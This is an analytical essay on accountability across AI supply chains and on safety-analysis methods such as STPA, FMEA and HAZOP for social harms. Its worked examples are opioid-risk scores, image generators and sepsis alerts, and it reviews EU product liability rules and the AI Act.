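Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see who is involved or what they do. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little about anyone further along. For example, some exam-monitoring software that universities buy contains Amazon's facial recognition. A university may know nothing about how Amazon trained it, and Amazon may have no information about the students being monitored.

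This makes it hard to assess risk. The company that trains a model knows its data and tests, while the customer knows who will use it and on whom. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows or controls enough to assess the risks reliably, and they doubt that risk management is suitable for such systems. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic for PDMP scores, because the vendor, the states and a few large pharmacy chains know each other and could share what they know. Their doubt is more convincing for a general-purpose model with thousands of customers.

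The problem is easy to reproduce with language models. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company in the supply chain can add its own prompt but can see only that one. Suppose a model summarises patients' records for doctors. Its maker tells it to be cautious about controlled drugs, a software vendor tells it to put warnings first, and a clinic tells it to write no more than three lines. Each instruction is sensible and nobody has read all three, but together they give the doctor three lines of warnings and no mention of the past surgery that explains them.

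An outside investigator would struggle too. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations supply which. Contracts add to the difficulty. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming liability for what happens when customers use it.

### Duties that follow control

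A party can have a duty to prevent further losses even if it was only one of several causes of an earlier loss. If the vendor can count surgeons correctly, it should, whether or not the doctor should also have arranged a handover. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. European data protection law already partly works this way. Cobbe and colleagues report that the EU's highest court has held several organisations responsible for one chain of data processing, including some with no access to the data. Each is typically responsible only for the parts it influences.

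Not every supplier needs a duty to act. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish the parts of a supply chain that determine its effects from those that a customer could replace without changing those effects. Replacing the company that hosts the PDMP software would probably not alter anyone's score, but replacing the company that wrote the formula would.

One objection is that powerful companies can use contracts to pass their duties to weaker ones. Cobbe and colleagues found a similar problem in the draft of the EU's AI Act. A customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider hadn't intended could have become responsible for how the provider had trained and tested it, which the customer had no means of checking. Analysts should therefore assign duties according to what each party can actually change, whatever the contract says. They should also consider what control a party could easily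 obtain. For example, a state that can't inspect the formula today could demand access when it renews the contract.

### One owner for each requirement

Several parties may be able to meet the same requirement, and each may leave it to the others, as happened in the teams of AI agents treating sepsis. Analysts should therefore name one owner for each requirement, the feedback the owner needs, a trigger for action and somebody to check. Here is one completed row, turned on its side, for the requirement about ending long-term opioid treatment. The numbers are illustrations:

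| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Another clinician sees the patient before the supply runs out |
| Owner | The clinic's medical director |
| Feedback | A daily list of patients whose treatment is ending, with the date each supply runs out and the date of the next appointment |
| Trigger and action | If a patient has seven days' supply left and no confirmed appointment, the director assigns another of the clinic's doctors to continue treatment |
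| Checker | The state health department, which samples records and telephones patients |

The medical director is a better owner than a committee, whose members might each expect someone else to act. A receptionist might notice the problem earlier but couldn't assign a doctor. The list has to arrive while the director can still help, so an annual count of emergency admissions wouldn't be enough. If the trigger is fixed in advance, nobody has to decide during a busy week whether a case is serious enough. The checker shouldn't report to the director. The licensing board would be independent too, but doctors who fear it might avoid taking on these patients.

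Some requirements need an owner who can see records from many clinics. One example is the requirement that the score must not increase wrongful refusals. A single clinic has too few patients to detect an increase, but a state official with records from hundreds of clinics might. If no suitable owner exists, the analysts should report the gap and say who could create the role, because writing "all parties" in the table would hide the gap.

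### When everyone monitors and nobody can stop the system

An owner also needs the authority to act. Suppose a PDMP vendor updates its formula and wrongful refusals rise across a state. The vendor's engineers notice more high scores, the pharmacy chain notices more unfilled prescriptions, and clinics receive more complaints, and they all report this to the state. The vendor says the state decides what clinicians see, but state officials believe only the vendor can withdraw an update. Clinics and pharmacies are legally required to consult the score. Patients continue to lose treatment even though everyone has monitored the system properly.

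A simple way to find this weakness is to ask who could turn off the score tonight and have that person try it in a drill. The plan should also cover what clinicians will use instead, because without the score they might overlook a dangerous combination of drugs. Hiding the score but still showing the prescriptions might be safer than shutting down the whole database.

Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, found less dramatic gaps of this kind at two banks. They interviewed people about MLOps, the practices for building, releasing and maintaining machine learning models. One bank used models to detect money laundering and had divided the work clearly. Data scientists owned the models, engineers were responsible for implementing them, and analysts decided which customers to review. The head of the department had ultimate responsibility.

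A new version of a model had to pass several checks, but a change to its data did not. The data belonged to the IT department, so the data scientists had to keep asking what had changed. They also monitored the models' output for signs of trouble, which let them detect some harmful changes, but they didn't control the data.

At the other bank, a model chose which customers would receive marketing emails. An outside firm had built it, and nobody had officially defined who inside the bank was responsible for the model or its output. An analyst checked the selection before the emails went out, and a colleague thought this made mistakes less likely. But the analyst saw only customer numbers and told the researchers that he didn't have enough tools or guidance to do the job properly. He could change the cut-off for selecting customers, but had been told not to do so too often. His department relied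 on the outside firm for changes to the model itself.

A pharmacist who had to review refusals using only the patients' scores would be in much the same position, but with more at stake, since an unwanted email does little harm.

The researchers propose ten guidelines, which they have not tested, including a multidisciplinary team from the start, feedback channels for stakeholders and a plan for monitoring. None of the ten headings mentions the authority to stop a model, so an organisation that adopts the guidelines should add it. The researchers don't describe a case at either bank in which nobody could stop a harmful model.

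### Compensation without finding the faulty part

These arrangements protect future patients, but they don't compensate the one who spent three nights in hospital. A claimant normally has to prove what caused an injury, which is difficult when many parties contributed. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, this "problem of many hands" has prompted arguments for strict liability, which requires a party to pay even if nobody proves it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for the parties best placed to prevent harm. It gives those parties a reason to take more care and spares victims the cost of harm that would otherwise look like bad luck.

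The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), takes this approach to defective products and expressly includes software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, as the directive did before a correction in May 2026. The earlier wording would have left products launched on 9 December under neither law, because the 1985 directive being replaced covers only products from before that day.

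The directive doesn't apply to a patient in Indiana, but suppose a company sold a similar score in Europe. A claimant there would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The new rules make this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence. Courts limit this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
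- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Presumed causation.** Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if this kind of damage is typical of such a defect.
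- **Excessive difficulty.** If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever was too hard to prove.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A claimant doesn't have to identify the faulty component. The manufacturer of the whole product is liable for a defective component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate, and the component's manufacturer is liable too. Courts can hold them jointly and severally liable, which means the claimant can recover the full amount from either. Whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law.

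A company also can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, or pay less because a third party, such as a doctor, contributed to the damage. These rules help the claimant only if the score was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The company could argue that it calculated the score correctly and warned clinicians not to rely on it alone. The claimant could answer that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and that refusals were foreseeable. If the score became unsafe because the company failed to make updates that were within its control, the company couldn't avoid liability by showing that the score was safe when first sold.

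A claim may still fail when the harm is diffuse. In the earlier illustration of a million patients, clinicians wrongly refuse 10,000 without a score and 15,000 with one. If the score only adds refusals, it causes one in three of the 15,000, so a patient with no other evidence can't show that it probably caused their own. Even if a patient proves a defect and the court therefore presumes causation, the company may use the same figure to rebut that presumption. All 15,000 could therefore lose in court, although the score harmed 5,000 of them. A patient whose clinician had named the score as the reason, as Elizabeth Amirault recalls hers doing, would have a stronger case.

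### Losses that product liability leaves out

The directive lists the kinds of damage that qualify, and many of the losses in the PDMP analysis are not among them:

| Category of loss | What the directive covers |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or disability | Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological damage |
| Disparity of benefit or harm | Nothing for unequal treatment itself |
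| Social or economic injury | Lost wages that result from a covered injury, but not a lost reputation or a privacy violation alone |
| Damage to the quality of healthcare | An injury that results from losing a doctor, but not the loss of the doctor |
| Coerced criminality or unsafe treatment | An overdose injury, but not an arrest |

The directive also covers damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the property or data is used professionally. Only individuals can claim, so a clinic can't recover lost income. The directive doesn't make the state liable as a regulator, or a doctor liable for merely using the score. Other laws, including data protection law, may fill some of these gaps.

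The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a party's fault had led to the system's output. These powers might have helped people with claims that product liability doesn't cover, such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving those claimants to rely on other EU rules and national law.

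The EU's AI Act addresses some of these losses before they occur. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services and certain users in banking and insurance to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using many high-risk systems. The assessment must cover the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It could supply much of the table of owners and triggers, but the organisation using the system has to write it and may depend on its supplier for information about training and testing.

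This duty was due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to two later dates. The date for these assessments is 2 December 2027.

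## Judging whether the analysis is sound

Full tables and tidy diagrams are weak grounds for trusting a rights assessment or similar analysis, because a team can complete them without finding any harm that would really happen. Better evidence would come from a trial in which several teams analysed the same system, some with STPA and some with another method, and someone later compared the harms they listed with the harms people suffered.

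The studies of STPA and social harms are more modest, consisting of interviews and worked cases, mostly from one circle of researchers. Shalaleh Rismani led the interviews, the text-to-image study and the development of PHASE. Edgar Jatho and Joshua Kroll co-wrote both the PDMP study and the interview study.

### What practitioners welcomed and doubted

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people from six companies. Each person's work involved the social and ethical risks of ML. The interviewer introduced STPA and FMEA in about five minutes each, using a new surgical technique and a car tyre as examples, then discussed each method for about ten minutes.

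The participants agreed that both methods would bring structure to work that often lacked it. They liked FMEA's ordered steps, which resembled exercises that some of them already ran. They also liked STPA's early attention to stakeholders and losses, and its four questions about each control action. One manager thought a control diagram would stop a team from looking for problems everywhere at once.

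Participants also expected problems with both methods. FMEA has no step for examining how people and software affect each other, so the analyst has to supply that knowledge. An ethicist warned that an STPA diagram replaces social life with stand-ins that will always leave something out, a risk called misabstraction. Participants asked how either method could work for a general-purpose model, which has no single use to analyse.

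Many participants thought their employers would make the methods hard to adopt. Product teams get credit for launches, and the people who find a risk may have no authority to order a change. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". STPA seemed harder to introduce because fewer people knew anything like it, and participants wanted proof that it worked before they tried it.

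These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, although engineers would have to make many of the changes. There was also too little time in the interviews for useful comments on loss scenarios. The participants' doubts about their employers deserve more weight than their praise for STPA, because they knew their employers well and had only just learned about STPA.

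### What each method adds

The text-to-image study comes closer to a test. Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to an image generator at three stages, without adapting them to social harms. One lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, or 60 to 72 hours in all.

| Stage | FMEA failure modes | Example | STPA unsafe control actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | A filter for foreign languages removes new English words | 22 | The team that sets ethical requirements sends them too late |
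| Combining the generator with safety filters | 14 | The prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | 16 | A new filter blocks most of the prompts that users want |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | None of the images suits the storyboard | 9 | The client explains the requirements late |
| Total | 47 | | 47 | |

The equal totals are a coincidence and are weak evidence of which method is more thorough. Failure modes and unsafe control actions are different kinds of entry, and the analyst chose how much to cover. For the filmmaker, FMEA covered only three of the seven steps in the work.

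Both methods revealed the problem with new English words, which the researchers had not seen discussed before. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might find that the generator doesn't recognise the words they use.

STPA also found problems between teams, including the late requirements and the risk that the product team might never see the results of the filter that checks finished images. The researchers thought FMEA was especially good for going through the steps of a process, but the comparison is one-sided because they name no harm that only FMEA found.

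FMEA adds a ranking. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. For social harms, the likelihood is often a guess. One of the 30 interviewees said of such concerns that nobody knows whether they are 10% or 90% likely. If a failure scores 6 for severity and 5 for difficulty of detection, changing its likelihood score from 1 to 9 raises the product from 30 to 270.

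The direction of the detection scale also matters. The interview study prints the scale backwards, with 10 for the failures that are easiest to detect, so anyone who copied it would rank those failures too high.

The study's evidence that unadapted methods find social harms is weaker than it looks, because the losses came largely from the interviews and workshops. In the workshops, a researcher presented a taxonomy of social harms and then led a discussion of the harms the artists perceived. Much of the social content was therefore there before either analysis began, and another orderly method might have used it equally well. The same person also carried out both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other.

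*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) distinguishes the methods more clearly. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart learned STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, then used them to find software safety requirements for train doors, traffic collision avoidance and anti-lock brakes. STPA was the most effective method but took the most time. Fault tree analysis was the least effective. The researchers planned to repeat the work with experts in industry.

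Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) also compared the two methods in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, a case study on failures of critical software. Neither comparison concerns social harms. An experiment on social harms would be harder to score, because engineers can largely agree on what a train door must do, while patients, doctors and police would disagree about the correct list of harms from a risk score.

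### Whether the harms are real

In the PDMP study, no comparison team analysed the same systems with a different method. Jatho and colleagues formed a team of seven for the risk score and one of five for facial recognition, with four people in both. They worked from public documents and published research. The study shows that people can use STPA to organise an analysis of social harms, but not that they found more than seven thoughtful people would have found in an ordinary discussion.

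Its central finding, that the score's target differed from the state's goal, was also already known. Jatho and colleagues reply that they identified this as a possible hazard in the first steps of STPA, whereas the earlier discovery had required substantial research. Their point about effort is reasonable, because a team that has to write down a system's purpose on the first day may well notice that the software has a different target. Noticing this before launch can prevent harm instead of only measuring it afterwards.

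But the team had used published research on similar models to work out what the score optimised, so the case can't show what STPA would reveal to people who hadn't read that research. Asking what the score was for and what it optimised might have worked just as quickly. STPA also can't replace the research, because Kilby measured error rates, while an STPA can only suggest measuring them. The public documents were also an imperfect guide, since the vendor later named overdose death as the target of one of its scores.

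A reader can test part of the study without outside evidence by checking whether at least one unsafe control action leads to each hazard. In the PDMP case, a leaked score is the only hazard that can cause all five kinds of loss, yet none of the 13 unsafe control actions leads to it. In the facial recognition case, the 32 unsafe control actions lead to only 16 of the 21 hazards. The other five include operator error and investigators' bias, each of which can cause all nine kinds of loss.

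These gaps exist because Jatho and colleagues analysed only some of the control loops. But they describe the linked tables as "a ready made list" of requirements for developers. A developer who took that literally would do nothing about leaked scores or badly trained operators.

The evidence for PHASE has similar limits. Rismani and colleagues relied on one lead analyst for all three cases, then checked the hazards against published research and with experts. These checks can catch mistakes, but they work less well for harms that the experts haven't thought of either. In the sepsis case, the hospital was running the alert in the background and not yet showing it to clinicians, so nobody could observe whether clinicians misunderstood it.

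The researchers also tried the guide on students in a graduate course and revised it in response, which probably made it easier to follow. It would take a different test to find out whether students who follow the guide identify real hazards. For example, the researchers could give students a system whose harms are well documented but unfamiliar to them.

### Would another team find the same hazards?

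Jatho and colleagues call STPA repeatable, but no second team repeated either of their cases. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, expect different analysts to draw different diagrams and list different hazards from the same sources. They consider this normal for methods that depend on judgement, and argue that they at least let other people inspect the judgements. This defence is fair, but a manager still wouldn't know how much of the hazard list would change with a different team.

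The text-to-image case gives a little evidence of how consistent such analyses are, because its links between hazards and losses appear in both the original study and the PHASE guide. Of the 54 possible links, 50 are the same in both. One difference is that the original study links harmful training data to a loss of quality, while the guide links it to a loss of diversity instead. The same person led both analyses and may have revised the links on purpose, so two independent analysts would probably agree less.

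An organisation can measure agreement itself by giving two teams the same documents, keeping them apart, and asking a third person to match the hazards on their lists. If the first team finds 12 hazards, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the teams have found 16 different hazards in total.

The number that both teams missed can be estimated with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12 hazards, or half. If it also found about half of all the hazards, its 10 imply a total of about 20:

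N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of hazards on both. About four hazards would still be missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams of developers tend to overlook the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. A second team of patients and pharmacists would give a better estimate and probably a more useful list. The PHASE researchers also recommend that several analysts, chosen for their differences, compare their results.

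### Choosing a method for the question

No single method suits every part of a system. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using FMEA, fault trees and several other methods in their analysis. They rejected them on theoretical grounds, without trying each one, but their reasons are also relevant to diffuse losses. For example, a fault tree has to start from a clear event, and a gradual loss of trust in doctors has no such event.

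Another option is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a group goes through a design with guide words such as "more", "late" and "other than", and asks what each would mean in practice. Rainer and Menon (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, propose techniques based on HAZOP for hazards that are hard to spot, including systemic racial discrimination and the flattening of cultural differences. They argue that finding such hazards takes creativity and collaboration. This seems right, because STPA's four questions can direct attention to an action, but somebody still has to imagine whom it might hurt.

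| Method | What it examines | Less suitable when | A question it suits in the PDMP case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How each part or step can fail | Every part works | How could a prescription end up on the wrong person's record? |
| Fault tree | Combinations of causes behind one event | The loss builds up gradually | How could an outsider obtain a patient's score? |
| HAZOP-based discussion | Departures from what the designers intended | The intention is unclear or disputed | Who other than a clinician might use the score? |
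| STPA | Who controls what, and with what feedback | People influence each other without controlling each other | Why would a doctor refuse a patient whose score is accurate? |
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Duties and controllers missing from written plans | Practice differs from the documents | Which official has the authority to withdraw the score? |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | How ordinary variations in work combine | The analyst can't learn how people really work | What do pharmacists skip on a busy afternoon? |

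STECA would suit outsiders in Jatho's position, because a gap in the public documents counts as a finding. An organisation that runs its own system could use STPA to analyse the relations between teams, and FMEA for well-defined steps such as data processing. The text-to-image researchers advise starting STPA before FMEA, because relations between the parts of a system are often harder to change than the parts themselves.

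### Answering the main objections

Control diagrams fit social influence poorly, as the PHASE researchers accept. For example, doctors in a small town might hear from colleagues that patients with chronic pain bring trouble, and stop accepting them. Nobody ordered them to, so no control action explains the change. The ombudsman's staff who objected to the map of Avola had a similar concern about human contact.

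One way to test an arrow in the diagram is to ask what the recipient can no longer do, or now has to do, because of it. If the answer is nothing, the analyst should record the influence in a separate list, along with the people it affects and anything that might weaken it. Inventing a controller to fit the influence into the diagram would mislead readers. If most of the important influences end up on that list, STPA is the wrong main method, and the team would learn more from interviews or FRAM.

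Another objection is that everything connects to everything, and the tables of hazards and losses seem to support this objection. In the text-to-image study, the analyst marked 67% of the possible links, about the same share as in Jatho and colleagues' two tables, and all nine hazards lead to a loss of reputation.

Such links may still be true, so deleting them to make the table look clearer would be a mistake. The analyst can instead write one sentence for each link explaining how the hazard leads to the loss and who suffers it, then remove any link that nobody can explain. When ranking the hazards, the team can set aside the losses that apply to all of them.

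The work is also slow. The STPA part of the text-to-image study took 30 to 36 hours, in addition to the workshops and interviews, and the researchers still describe the result as an illustration, not a complete analysis. A week or two is a short time to spend analysing a score that affects millions of patients, but it may be too long for a tool that one office uses to sort its mail.

When the analysis finishes matters more than how many hours it takes, because a team that finishes after the launch has much less chance of changing the design. A team with only a week should follow one serious loss through to a tested change, because that would protect more people than a list of fifty hazards with no remedies.

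The hardest danger to remove is that people will mistake a completed table for evidence that the system is safe. The PHASE guide ends with a list of loss scenarios and does not cover developing safety requirements, so a team could complete every step without changing the system. A manager could then show the tables to a regulator as proof that the team had taken care.

STPA and FMEA also can't determine whether a system should exist. The interview study gives the example of software that classifies people by gender. Analysts might make it slightly safer, but that would not address the objection to leaving that judgement to a machine. The decision to use a system should therefore be made in a separate meeting, with people who have the authority to reject it.

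### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer should be someone who did not carry out the analysis. They can start quickly by tracing one loss through the hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios to a requirement, then tracing a different requirement back to a loss. Either trace may reveal a missing link. In the PHASE guide's teaching example, the hazard "The judge misuses the system" is not linked to a loss, although the guide requires one.

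Small errors in the tables can also show how carefully anyone has read them. The published sepsis analysis lists a training dataset that complies with privacy rules as a hazard, when the analyst clearly meant one that does not comply.

| Question | Visible symptom of failure |
|---|---|
| Did people who could be harmed help to list the losses? | The company's reputation is on the list, but a patient's lost income is not |
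| Do the losses and hazards leave causes open? | "Biased data" is on either list |
| Are the hazards few and similarly broad? | One concerns a mislabelled photograph and the next a national policy |
| Does the boundary include everyone whose decisions matter? | Every remedy is a change to the model |
| Does somebody learn what happens to the people affected? | No feedback arrow starts from a patient after a refusal |
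| Does each unsafe control action have a context? | An entry says only "provides the score" |
| Did the analysts consider a system with no faults? | Every loss scenario begins with an error |
| Does each hazard have an unsafe control action or another path that leads to it? | A hazard in the first table never appears again |
| Can somebody explain each link to a loss? | Nearly every cell has a mark, and none has a sentence to support it |
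| Could the organisation detect a small rise in a common loss? | The plan relies on complaints or on the model's accuracy |
| Does each requirement have one owner with the power to act? | The owner is "all parties", or someone who can only send a report |
| Has a second team looked for hazards independently? | Everyone who worked on the lists belongs to one department |
| Is the analysis up to date? | It is older than the latest model or the latest rule about using it |
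| Did the analysis change anything? | The design and procedures are the same as before |
| Could the organisation still decide against the system? | The launch date was final before the analysis began |

If the analysis fails any of the first four questions, the team usually has to repeat much of it, because the later steps depend on the losses, the hazards and the boundary. The team can often fix a failure on a later question without redoing the rest, for example by naming an owner or adding a missing control action. If the launch date was already final, the reviewer should raise that with whoever can change the date before spending time on the tables.
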